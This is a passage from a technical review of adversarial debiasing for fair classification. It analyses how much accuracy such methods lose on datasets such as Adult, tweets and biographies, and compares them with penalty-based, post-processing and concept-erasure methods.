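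The 2.5-point figure is uncertain. The test set has 15,060 people, and if about 15% of them received a positive prediction, chance variation in the test set alone would give each parity gap a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. The weight-50 network may therefore have been no fairer than the weight-5 network, in which case all 3.5 points of extra error were excess. If the weight-50 network's true gap was only 2 points, the matching mixture would still have a slightly lower error, 19.6% rather than 20.1%. A more serious problem is that the table omits the spread over runs. A single bad run could have produced the 20.1%, so the calculation shows that this particular network lost accuracy needlessly, but not that a weight of 50 always causes such a loss.

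### Tweets with equal base rates

On Adult, a sufficiently accurate classifier must lose some accuracy to satisfy parity. Elazar and Goldberg removed this complication by balancing their data so that every combination of label and attribute was equally common. The base-rate gap and the lower bound were therefore both zero.

They used two collections of tweets, each with about 160,000 for training. In one, the attribute was race, which an earlier study had inferred from the authors' locations and words. The other had manual labels for the authors' gender and age. One task was to predict whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative. The other was to predict whether a mention of another user had been removed. The encoder was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word.

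| Task and attribute | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, adversary | Attacker, plain | Attacker, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Accuracy fell by about two to three points in three of the four cases and rose slightly in the fourth. The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case, but attackers still beat chance by 6 to 13 points. For sentiment and race, an attacker did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training (59.7%).

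The loss of task accuracy did not track the amount of information removed. In the mention task with race, the attacker's accuracy fell by 8.4 points with no loss of task accuracy. With gender, the attacker's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, yet task accuracy fell by 1.9. If the losses came only from hiding the attribute, we would expect task accuracy to fall more for race than for gender.

Some of these losses may be unavoidable even though the bound is zero. As the example with equal base rates in the previous section showed, parity can still reduce accuracy when the inputs are more informative for one group than for the other. One way to check is to compare how often the plain network predicts "yes" in each group. If the rates were equal, an encoder that passed on only the network's yes-or-no predictions would reveal nothing about the attribute and preserve accuracy, so the unavoidable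 loss would be zero. Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage but not these rates, so it remains unknown whether any of the loss was unavoidable.

They also made the sentiment data unbalanced. In their example of such a split, one group writes 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The plain network's accuracy rose to 79.5%, because signs of race now helped predict sentiment, and the attacker's accuracy rose to 73.5%. Adding an adversary lowered these accuracies to 76.8% and 60.6%. If the race data, including the test tweets, had the same 80/20 split, the base-rate gap was 60 points and no classifier satisfying exact parity could exceed 70% accuracy. The debiased network's 76.8% then implies a remaining parity gap of at least 13.6 points, so it lost little accuracy but was not fully debiased.

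Götte (2023), in *The Effect of Adversarial Debiasing on Model Performance*, used simulated data, which allow still finer control, to vary the sampling bias and the distribution of the target. Adversarial debiasing significantly improved performance in some scenarios, impaired it in others, and made no significant difference in the rest. A performance loss measured on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on another, even with the same method.

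### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to stop the leakage by strengthening the adversary in three ways. The figures below are for the balanced data, with leakage in percentage points above 50%.

| Change to the adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (300 hidden units, weight 1, one adversary) | 64.7% accurate, 6.0 leakage | 75.6%, 8.5 | 72.5%, 7.3 |
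| 8,000 hidden units | 65.0%, 7.1 | 75.7%, 5.4 | 71.9%, 9.8 |
| Weight 1.5 | 64.9%, 7.4 | 75.6%, 4.9 | 72.5%, 6.8 |
| Weight 5 | 50.0%, no leakage reported | 73.6%, 6.5 | 69.0%, 3.2 |
| Three adversaries | 66.5%, 6.5 | 75.3%, 4.9 | 72.1%, 6.7 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8%, 4.8 | 74.3%, 4.1 | 70.1%, 5.7 |

No single change worked best in every case, and no setting completely stopped the encoder from leaking the attribute. Combining the changes didn't help either. The idea behind using several adversaries is that each starts from different random weights and may detect a different trace of the attribute, so the encoder can't defeat them all by removing one trace.

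For gender, raising the adversary's weight from 1 to 1.5 cut leakage from 8.5 to 4.9 points with no change in accuracy. For sentiment, using three adversaries instead of one raised accuracy by 1.8 points and leakage by half a point. These results suggest that the standard adversarial networks were not on the Pareto front, so some of their accuracy loss was avoidable. However, the evidence is weakened because each result seems to come from a single run, and the best of many settings may have scored well by chance.

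On the unbalanced data, a larger or more heavily weighted adversary increased leakage. Five adversaries reduced it from 10.6 to 8.6 points, but accuracy fell from 76.8% to 71.5%.

Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of two encoders, one leaky and one trained with five adversaries, to locate the leak. An attacker predicted race with 67.8% accuracy when the recurrent layers came from the leaky encoder and the word vectors from the adversarially trained one, and with 59.3% accuracy when the two were swapped. Most of the information about race therefore came through the recurrent layers, which combine words into a sentence. The word vectors also contributed, perhaps because those for rare words typical of one group received too few updates for the adversary to have much effect on them.

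They also ruled out the possibility that the encoder had merely memorized how to hide the attribute in its training tweets. If it had, attackers would have failed on those tweets, but they succeeded there too, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%.

### Leakage that did not carry over to new samples

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether these attackers had learned anything general about gender and age. They repeated the mention task, trained attackers on the original Twitter collection, and tested them on new authors from that collection and on other texts.

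| Where the attacker was tested | Age, plain | Age, adversary | Gender, plain | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| A separate set of labelled tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

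Outside the original collection, most attackers did little better than guessing, even on the plain network's representations. Age on blogs was an exception, with more leakage after debiasing than before. Twenty-eight human raters could not tell whether men or women had written the tweets for which the attackers had identified gender most confidently. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on accidental patterns in one sample, and that such patterns would not bias decisions on new data. They add that this does not show whether adversarial training is a good or bad way to remove bias.

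In the gender and age experiments, task accuracy fell by about two points, apparently because the encoder suppressed patterns that mostly don't recur elsewhere. This loss of accuracy came with little practical improvement in fairness.

I would not extend this to race. Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the race experiments, and the signals of race are probably more stable across samples because the race labels came partly from the writers' words. The transfer test can also miss gender information that is still present. An attacker trained on tweets may fail on blogs because blogs reveal gender differently, and a new attacker trained on the blogs might succeed.

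### Entangled features

Part of the accuracy loss arises because the adversary's gradient also affects features that don't encode the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to predict the attribute may also use task features, even when it could reach 100% accuracy without them.

In a hypothetical example, four people are each represented by two numbers. The first number gives their profession (1 for doctors, −1 for nurses), and the sign of the second gives their gender (positive for women).

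| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bea | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Carl | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

The gender feature alone separates the women from the men, with Ann and Carl at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The sum of the two features also separates them, and puts everybody at a distance of $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A classifier that maximizes the smallest distance, as the proof assumes, therefore uses the sum. If a removal method deletes the sum, only the difference remains. Ann and Carl become identical although their professions differ, so the method destroys task information, yet the difference still reveals the genders of Bea and Dan. With gradient reversal, an adversary that uses the sum would likewise push the encoder to change both features.

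Kumar and colleagues tested this first with null-space removal, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier for the attribute and deletes the direction it uses. They started from "clean" task classifiers, which were trained not to use the attribute, so a good removal method should not affect them. In one artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words in sentences whose length was correlated with the answer. Its accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and faster when the correlation was stronger. On a task about contradictory sentences, accuracy also fell to chance unless the correlation was zero. The task classifier stayed fixed while its inputs changed, so retraining it might have recovered some accuracy.

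With adversarial training, the main failure was that the classifier kept using the attribute, and the results don't show the same destruction of task features. Kumar and colleagues measured the classifier's reliance on the attribute by comparing its accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples that go against the correlation. Adversarial training reduced this reliance in the contradiction task but did not remove it, and made no significant difference in two Twitter tasks. In the number-word task, a classifier trained normally did not rely on sentence length, but one trained with an adversary did.

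Evidence from other removal methods also points to entanglement. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, applied one erasure method to representations from several language models. The method preserved more task information with the more capable models, whose representations separated the attribute from the task more cleanly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, varied the dependence between the attribute and the rest of the input in a simulation, and found that small amounts of dependence caused similarly small losses.

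Some of the accuracy lost to entanglement is unavoidable when removing the attribute, because some useful content also reveals it. The excess loss occurs when the encoder or the adversary mixes features that are separate in the data.

### Conflicting gradients

The projection update of Zhang and colleagues is meant for cases where the task gradient and the adversary's gradient point in nearly the same direction. To create such cases, Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, kept the inputs of the Adult data but changed the income labels to produce different correlations between label and gender, starting from the original 0.21. They then compared plain subtraction with the projection update.

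The fairness measure was the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates divided by the higher, so 1 is exact parity. The projection update gave a higher ratio at every correlation. With plain subtraction and ordinary gradient descent, the ratio was high early in training but dropped quickly, and the network never had a high ratio and high accuracy at the same time. How quickly the adversary weight decayed during training made little difference.

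This shows that conflicting gradients can prevent a network from becoming fair. It is weaker evidence that they reduce accuracy unnecessarily, because the two kinds of update ended at different levels of fairness. *A Tale of Fairness Revisited* (Mashaido and Moh Tangongho, 2021), a small report on the COMPAS data with race as the attribute, comes closer to comparing accuracy at equal fairness. Accuracy was 83.9% with plain subtraction and 88.1% with the projection update, and the report describes fairness as maintained. It doesn't include repeated runs, however, and it gives a threshold of 61 for the second network. If that is the ratio of acceptance rates in percent, it is well below the report's own standard of 80%.

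### Collapse towards a constant

Whether the training objective favours a constant representation depends on the adversary weight and on the data. Suppose the prediction layer and the adversary are both ideal. Their average losses then equal the uncertainty about $Y$ and $A$ that remains once $Z$ is known, and the objective becomes

$$E = \text{constant} - I(Y;Z) + \lambda \, I(A;Z)$$

where $I(Y;Z)$ is the amount of information that $Z$ contains about the label, and $I(A;Z)$ the amount about the attribute. A constant representation contains neither, so another representation is better only if $I(Y;Z) > \lambda \, I(A;Z)$.

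On Adult, a representation consisting of the true label alone would contain 0.557 nats of information about income and, because the base rates differ by gender, 0.025 nats about gender. It scores higher on the objective than a constant representation only while the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below about 22. At a weight of 5 it scores well above the constant, but at 50 it scores lower, even though it predicts income perfectly.

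Even at a weight of 50, any representation that is informative about income and independent of gender is better than a constant. But training has to find such a representation in small steps, and most useful features along the way also reveal gender. This might explain why Zhao and Gordon's weight-50 network lost much of its advantage over a constant "no" without becoming noticeably fairer.

Elazar and Goldberg's tweet data give a clearer case. In the balanced data, the true label contains no information about race, so predicting it correctly would score better on the objective than a constant answer at any adversary weight. At a weight of 5, even the plain network's imperfect answers would score better than a constant, unless the two groups' shares of positive answers differed by more than about 16 points. Yet the sentiment network trained at that weight stayed at 50% accuracy. Unless the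 plain network was that biased, the whole 17-point loss was due to training rather than the objective.

Collapse is harder to judge when label and attribute are strongly correlated. On the three most correlated datasets of Celis and Keswani, a standard implementation of the method of Zhang and colleagues predicted 0 for everybody. Celis and Keswani also added an input of pure noise (or a constant) to their own method and found that the classifier gave it more weight, relative to the real inputs, as the correlation rose. Much of this may be unavoidable. With two equal groups whose base rates are 90% and 10%, a correlation of 0.8, a classifier with perfect inputs can reach only 60% accuracy under exact parity, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

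Representations can also collapse under methods that don't use an adversary. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the attribute, but their representations collapsed and lost much of the useful information. Linear removal methods kept most of the useful information but leaked the attribute.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes a method that hides the attribute by reducing the number of dimensions in the representation. On short biographies, with profession as the task, reducing the dimensions beyond a certain point hid little more of the attribute but significantly harmed task performance. The same pattern appeared on Adult between weights 5 and 50, so the sharp final drop in task performance is not unique to adversaries.

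### Unstable training

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, stronger adversaries made training slower and less reliable. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance until the sixth epoch. With ten, the model could not learn the task. Accuracy also took many more epochs to settle when the adversary had a large weight.

Fixing the number of epochs, as Zhao and Gordon did, makes the comparison fair in one sense, because every network gets the same amount of training. But if a heavily weighted adversary slows learning, the network may not have finished training, and the resulting loss of accuracy would look like an effect of debiasing. Training each network until its validation results stop improving would separate the two effects.

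Some of the measured loss may also come from single failed runs, as in the tweet results of Han and colleagues. Practitioners who can discard failed runs can avoid that loss.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the adversary enforce a weaker form of independence. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data* (2021) argues that the representation should be independent of the attribute only among examples with the same label, the condition that Zhao, Coston and colleagues use for equalized odds. This removes the most direct conflict between the two losses but changes the fairness criterion, so it does not help when demographic parity is required.

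*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* tries to stabilize training instead. Its networks learn smooth curves in place of fixed activation functions, which should keep the gradients from changing abruptly. After each epoch, the method also compares the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates with a target and raises the adversary weight if the ratio is too low. With a target of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.72, the shortfall is $(0.9 - 0.72)/0.9 = 0.2$, and the weight rises by 0.2 times a learning rate. The method keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1 to avoid the extreme values that cause collapse.

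The test data were applications to a computer science department, with low family income as one of the attributes. On the larger dataset of 26,243 applications, with the paper's recommended optimizer, the new network was 82.5% accurate and an ordinary adversarial network was 77.8% accurate. But the new network's parity gap was 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary one. On the smaller dataset, the new network was also more accurate and had a larger gap (with the Adam optimizer, 74.9% against 72.6%, and 2.8 points against 0.9). The gain in accuracy could therefore come partly from weaker debiasing.

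The fairness figures are also hard to reconcile. For the 82.5% network, the paper reports a 99.25% ratio of acceptance rates, which would limit the parity gap to 0.75 points, but the same table gives a gap of 3.2. The training loss still had pronounced spikes. The main comparison changes both the type of network and the weighting rule, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

Other researchers have dropped the adversary altogether. Akbari and colleagues measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when people with similar representations tend to share the same attribute value. For $n$ people it is estimated as

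$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ contains the similarity of every pair of representations, $L$ the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if representation and attribute are independent. Because it is a fixed formula, there is no second network to train or to fall behind.

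Akbari and colleagues argue that removing the attribute in a single optimization is likely to give a poor solution, because weak but useful task signals get lost when removing the attribute competes with performing the task. They instead train a sequence of encoders. Each one removes some of the dependence on the attribute, and an intermediate step then makes the remaining task information easier to find without making the attribute more visible. In their experiments, this gave higher task performance at every level of removal than the competing methods, including an adversarial method that retrains the language model itself. If that result holds, the adversarial method lost more accuracy than its level of removal required.

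Simai and colleagues use a simpler objective with two terms. A decoder has to rebuild the input from $Z$ and the attribute, and an HSIC penalty pushes $Z$ towards independence from the attribute:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{HSIC}(Z, A)$$

This closely resembles the variational fair autoencoder of 2015. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is fully independent of the attribute, then $Z$ keeps as much information about the input as any representation independent of the attribute can. The reconstruction term also works against collapse, because a decoder can't rebuild the input from a constant. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach this ideal solution. It also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is false whenever base rates differ and the label is worth keeping.

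On the biographies, with gender as the attribute, this method predicted professions more accurately at a given level of leakage than the method of Akbari and colleagues, even when only theirs used the profession labels in training. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also reports a method that removed all measurable information about the attribute and kept most of the useful information.

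These newer methods mostly edit the representations of an already trained language model, whereas the adversaries of Zhao and Gordon and of Elazar and Goldberg shaped the encoder while it was learning the task. A large pretrained model may already separate task and attribute better than a small network trained from scratch, in which case removing the attribute would appear to reduce accuracy less, whatever the method.

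## Comparisons with other debiasing methods

If another method is more accurate than adversarial debiasing on the same data and with the same fairness gap, part of the accuracy loss from adversarial debiasing was avoidable. This test requires the gaps to be equal on a fairness criterion that both methods are designed to satisfy, and few published comparisons meet that condition.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy losses were common across 17 debiasing methods, so the question here is whether adversarial debiasing reduces accuracy more than the others do.

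### A benchmark with common settings

*FFB*, a benchmark by Han, Chi and colleagues, compares debiasing methods by training networks under the same conditions on ten tabular datasets and four tasks with face photographs, plus a smaller test on text. The benchmark used 45,079 training runs and 14,428 GPU hours. Two of the methods use an adversary. AdvDebias gives the adversary the network's predictions. LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues, gives it the representation and adds a decoder that reconstructs the input. The remaining methods add a fixed penalty to the task loss, such as the parity gap or the HSIC between predictions and attribute.

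The HSIC penalty had the best trade-off between bias and accuracy overall, especially on tabular data, though it did less well on photographs. Results for the AdvDebias networks were scattered across the plots and didn't form a curve. LAFTR is also adversarial, but its fairness varied less during training than that of any other method. So not every adversarial method is unstable, although the benchmark doesn't show which of LAFTR's features made it more stable.

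*FFB* ranks the methods but does not quantify how much more accuracy adversarial debiasing loses than the others. The researchers scaled each network's accuracy and bias by those of the network without debiasing, pooled the datasets in one plot, and gave no table of accuracies at matching levels of bias. They also used the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule for every method, which may have disadvantaged adversarial debiasing because an adversary is harder to train than a fixed penalty.

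### Numbers for Adult

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* supplies such numbers for one dataset, with a training schedule much like that of *FFB*. It proposes a penalty on the distance between $p$ and $q$, the two groups' distributions of predicted probabilities:

$$D(p, q) = -\log \frac{\left(\int p(x)\,q(x)\,dx\right)^2}{\int p(x)^2\,dx \int q(x)^2\,dx}$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are the same, so the penalty is zero exactly then. The results for Adult, with gender as the attribute, are averages over repeated runs:

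| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.6% | 90.8% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 83.1% | 16.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Parity-gap penalty | 82.4% | 86.9% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| HSIC penalty | 82.9% | 87.3% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 90.8% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
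| Hardt and colleagues' correction after training | 80.3% | 84.4% | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |

Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the parity gap. A shifted decision threshold can't explain the loss of accuracy, because AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell by almost eight points.

Random replacement, the crude baseline of Hort and colleagues, helps estimate how much of the adversary's accuracy loss was avoidable. Replacing about 1% of the plain network's predictions with "no" would reduce its gap from 16.5 points to the adversary's average of 16.3, and lower accuracy by about 0.1 points. But the adversary's gap had a standard deviation of 7.5 points between runs, so some runs probably did become fairer, which the average doesn't show. With that mean and spread, the least favourable case for random replacement has half the runs near a gap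 of 9 points and half near 24. Random replacement that left gaps no larger than these would average about 83.2% accuracy, still 1.6 points above the adversary. On these figures, at least 1.6 of the four points of accuracy lost were avoidable.

The table also shows that a method can improve one measure of fairness while worsening another. The parity penalty nearly closed the parity gap but more than doubled the equal-opportunity gap. The correction after training had the smallest equal-opportunity gap, which it is designed to reduce, and the lowest accuracy of all the methods.

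### How widely each study searched

The paper that proposed the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty lists ten weights tried for the adversary, between 0.5 and 3.5, and fifteen for the penalty, from one millionth to 150.

The adversary weights tested may not have been high enough. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, about half of the reduction in the parity gap came between adversary weights of 1 and 5. The ten weights above are all below 5, as are those for AdvDebias in *FFB*, which end at 4. This explanation is tentative because weights from different implementations aren't strictly comparable. Their scale depends on the losses and on where the adversary is attached to the network.

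Zhao and Gordon's network at weight 5 is also the best evidence against the table's comparison. It was 83.4% accurate with a gap of 3.2 points, versus 83.0% and 2.1 points for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. Compared with the plain network in each study, the adversary reduced accuracy by 0.9 points and the gap by 15.7 points, while the penalty reduced accuracy by 2.6 points and the gap by 14.4 points.

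That comparison somewhat favors the adversary. It left a gap one point larger, and accuracy falls fastest as the last points of a gap are closed. Its plain network was also less accurate (84.3% against 85.6%), so it had less accuracy to lose. The two studies prepared the data separately, and Zhao and Gordon's table doesn't report variation across runs. Still, a different implementation of an adversary lost almost as little accuracy as the best method in the table, so it is hard to attribute the 81.6% to adversarial training in general.

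### Correcting the predictions afterwards

An adversary normally works while the network is still learning its task. If this joint training caused the excess loss, then separating the two aims should recover some accuracy. Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*. They train an ordinary model $f$, freeze it, and train a second model $g$ whose output they add to the first. The second model minimizes

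$$D(f + g,\, f) + \lambda \, F(f + g)$$

where $D$ measures how far the corrected predictions move from the original ones, and $F$ is large when an adversary can predict the attribute from the corrected predictions. The true labels do not appear anywhere in this second step.

It may seem that ignoring the labels must cost accuracy. For linear regression it costs nothing. Let $X\beta_f$ be the plain model's predictions, fitted by least squares. The errors $y - X\beta_f$ are then orthogonal to every column of $X$, so for any other weights $\beta$

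$$\|X\beta - y\|^2 = \|X\beta - X\beta_f\|^2 + \|X\beta_f - y\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on $\beta$, so staying close to the labels and to the plain predictions are the same goal, and adding the same fairness term to both gives the same solution. For classifiers, the two solutions can differ. Eberhard and colleagues prove that, if both methods reach their optimum and are equally fair, their losses differ little when the plain model's errors are unrelated to the difference between the two corrections.

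They tested this with boosted decision trees instead of neural networks, and with logistic regression as the adversary. For each dataset they ran five-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds, and chose the weights so that both groups received favourable predictions at about the same rate. (The paper calls this equalized odds, but it is demographic parity.)

| Dataset and attribute | Plain model | Adversary during training | Adversarial correction afterwards |
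|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult, sex | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| COMPAS, race | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

The accuracy of the two debiased models always differs by less than 0.1 points, so joint training was evidently not the cause of the accuracy loss in these models. But the study only compares two ways of using an adversary, and a fixed penalty might have reduced accuracy less than either.

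The three datasets don't deserve equal weight. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 customers have good credit, so predicting "good" for everyone is 70% accurate and perfectly fair by this measure. Both debiased models did slightly worse than that. Results on this dataset also vary widely between runs. In ten runs of the plain network in *FFB*, the parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, and *FFB* advises against using the dataset. On Adult, the plain trees didn't predict a high income for any woman and were about five points less accurate than the plain network in *FFB*. A stronger model might have shown a larger difference between the two approaches, or a larger loss of accuracy.

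### Debiasing only the last layers

*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) leaves the encoder biased and retrains only the layers after it. The method pairs people who have the same label but belong to different groups, then averages their representations. Suppose a man's representation is (0.9, 1) and a woman's is (0.7, −1), where the second number encodes gender. Their average is (0.8, 0), which cancels out gender. The new prediction layers train on these averages to predict the mean of the two probabilities that the plain network gave, so they have little opportunity to learn to use the second number.

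After training, the layers again receive ordinary representations, which still encode gender, so an attacker could recover it as easily as before. The method is therefore an alternative to adversarial debiasing only for making decisions fairer. It does not help someone who wants to share the representation without revealing gender.

On Adult, on a dataset of medical expenditure (MEPS) and on photographs from CelebA, Du and colleagues compared trade-off curves averaged over ten runs. The adversary did reduce bias, but with a larger drop in accuracy than the other methods, and its training was unstable on photographs. They suspect that it removed useful information along with the attribute. The curves come without exact figures, but a side experiment on MEPS, with race as the attribute, gives some. It applies the new prediction layers to three different encoders:

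| Encoder under the new layers | Accuracy | Ratio of favourable rates | Equalized-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.9% | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| Debiased with an equalized-odds penalty | 83.4% | 0.980 | −0.049 |
| Debiased with an adversary | 82.6% | 0.971 | −0.085 |

The original network, with no debiasing, had 86.2%, 0.866 and −0.210. The adversarial encoder was less accurate and less fair than the encoder trained with a penalty. Excess loss would be expected to produce this pattern, but each row is a single point on a trade-off curve, and the adversary was again the rival to the method being proposed.

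The results on photographs are harder to use. The task was to predict wavy hair, with gender as the protected attribute. The debiased network was 66.8% accurate with the new layers, or 64.1% when the researchers retrained only the last layer. According to *FFB*, about 68% of CelebA images have the more common label for this task, and a plain network reaches 82.5% accuracy. If the test images had the same mix, always predicting that label would have been more accurate than either debiased network. Ranking methods at such low accuracy is little help to a user choosing between them.

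Methods without an adversary can also lose a lot of accuracy on CelebA. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, a plain network trained to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" had a parity gap of 51.7 points between men and women. Five different penalties reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 4 points, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to between 62.4% and 65.5%. On a census income dataset, the parity penalty reduced the gap from 10.3 points to one and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. The choice of dataset mattered far more here than the choice among the five penalties. An adversary that loses ten points of accuracy on the "attractive" task could be doing well.

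### Adversaries that receive the label

In text classification, some comparisons come from researchers with the opposite incentive. Han, Baldwin and Cohn set out to improve adversarial training, and tested it against FairBatch (the resampling method from the tweet experiment) and INLP (the null-space removal method that Kumar and colleagues criticized).

A standard adversary enforces demographic parity, but they judge fairness by true positive rates. Their improved adversary therefore receives the label, which in the biographies is the profession. Before it predicts the group, it transforms the representation $h$ into

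$$h^a = s(h) + m_y(h)$$

All professions share the function $s$, while $m_y$ is specific to the person's profession $y$. For a nurse, the adversary can use signs of gender that matter only among nurses.

For the biographies, the groups were the four combinations of gender and economic status, and fairness is 100 minus the gap in true positive rates. For each method, Han and colleagues chose the fairest network that stayed within an accuracy allowance of 5% on validation data:

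| Method | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 81.5% | 55.5 |
| INLP | 80.4% | 59.4 |
| FairBatch | 80.6% | 61.8 |
| Standard adversary | 77.2% | 62.0 |
| Standard adversary, enlarged | 77.9% | 62.1 |
| Several different adversaries | 78.1% | 62.6 |
| Adversary with the label | 77.6% | 63.7 |

FairBatch and the standard adversary were almost equally fair, but FairBatch was 3.4 points more accurate. The selection rule exaggerates the adversary's excess loss because it picks the fairest network within the allowance, regardless of accuracy. If one adversarial network had a fairness of 61 and an accuracy of 80%, and another had 62 and 77%, the rule would choose the second. FairBatch kept its accuracy partly because it produced no fairer network for the rule to choose.

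The full curves avoid this problem. On both the biographies and the tweets from the earlier section, the standard adversary did consistently worse than the adversary given the label, so part of its accuracy loss was avoidable. FairBatch had about the same trade-off as the adversary given the label over the range of fairness it covered, but it could not reach the same maximum fairness. With an allowance of 10% on the biographies, a combination of several adversaries given the label reached a fairness of 71.6 at 73.1% accuracy, while FairBatch stayed at 61.8.

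Some of the accuracy lost with the standard adversary was due to its small size. On the tweets, networks trained with it averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the plain network, and varied by ten points between runs. When Han and colleagues used an adversary with nearly four times as many parameters, average accuracy rose to 72.5% and its standard deviation fell to 2.3 points, while fairness fell only from 92.9 to 92.0. A larger adversary helped little on the biographies, where one with about fifty times as many parameters recovered 0.7 of the 4.3 points lost.

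Experiments on text support the claim that adversarial training is competitive once tuned, provided that the adversary is trained for the same criterion used to evaluate the method and that there is enough compute for the search. Han and colleagues tried 108 settings on the tweets and 162 on the biographies, with five runs each. The total across all methods was about 766 GPU hours, even though the search trained only small networks on top of fixed, pretrained language models. For a user who can do only a few runs, a method that works at the first attempt may be more accurate in practice than adversarial training, even if both have the same bias-accuracy front when fully tuned.

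### Erasing the attribute from a finished representation

Concept erasure methods take a trained encoder and remove the attribute from its representations, usually by deleting certain directions. INLP finds these directions by training one linear classifier after another, while LEACE calculates them from covariances in a single step. RLACE and KCE find them by optimizing against an adversary, which is linear for RLACE and nonlinear for KCE. Because the encoder is already trained, comparing these methods tests adversarial search separately from encoder learning.

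Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) report such a comparison in *KINDER*, which also proposes a new eraser of that name. KINDER first turns each representation into a long list of cosines of random combinations of its coordinates. It then averages this list within each group and deletes the directions in which the group averages differ. If the rows of $X$ are the lists and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the cleaned representation is

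$$R = X(I - QQ^\top)$$

The cosines serve the same purpose as the features $\psi$ in the MMD penalty of Louizos and colleagues. That penalty pushes the groups' averages together during training, whereas KINDER makes them equal by construction, up to estimation error. Equal averages imply full independence from the attribute only under stronger assumptions, so an attacker could still exploit a difference that the chosen averages don't capture.

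For the biographies and the tweets, the encoder was BERT, a pretrained language model. The gap is the root mean square of the differences in true positive rates, and the last column for each dataset gives the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of whichever group has the lowest:

| Eraser | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Worst-group F1 | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Worst-group F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
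| None | 80.9% | 16.2 | 70.7 | 80.1% | 17.5 | 62.1 |
| INLP | 80.7% | 14.9 | 70.3 | 79.8% | 17.9 | 61.5 |
| LEACE | 80.7% | 14.5 | 70.5 | 79.9% | 18.6 | 61.1 |
| SUP (another projection method) | 80.8% | 15.9 | 71.0 | 79.8% | 16.8 | 61.8 |
| RLACE (adversarial) | 79.8% | 14.8 | 69.1 | 79.1% | 16.9 | 61.0 |
| KCE (adversarial) | 79.8% | 16.5 | 68.6 | 79.2% | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| KINDER | 81.9% | 15.2 | 73.9 | 79.2% | 14.1 | 65.3 |

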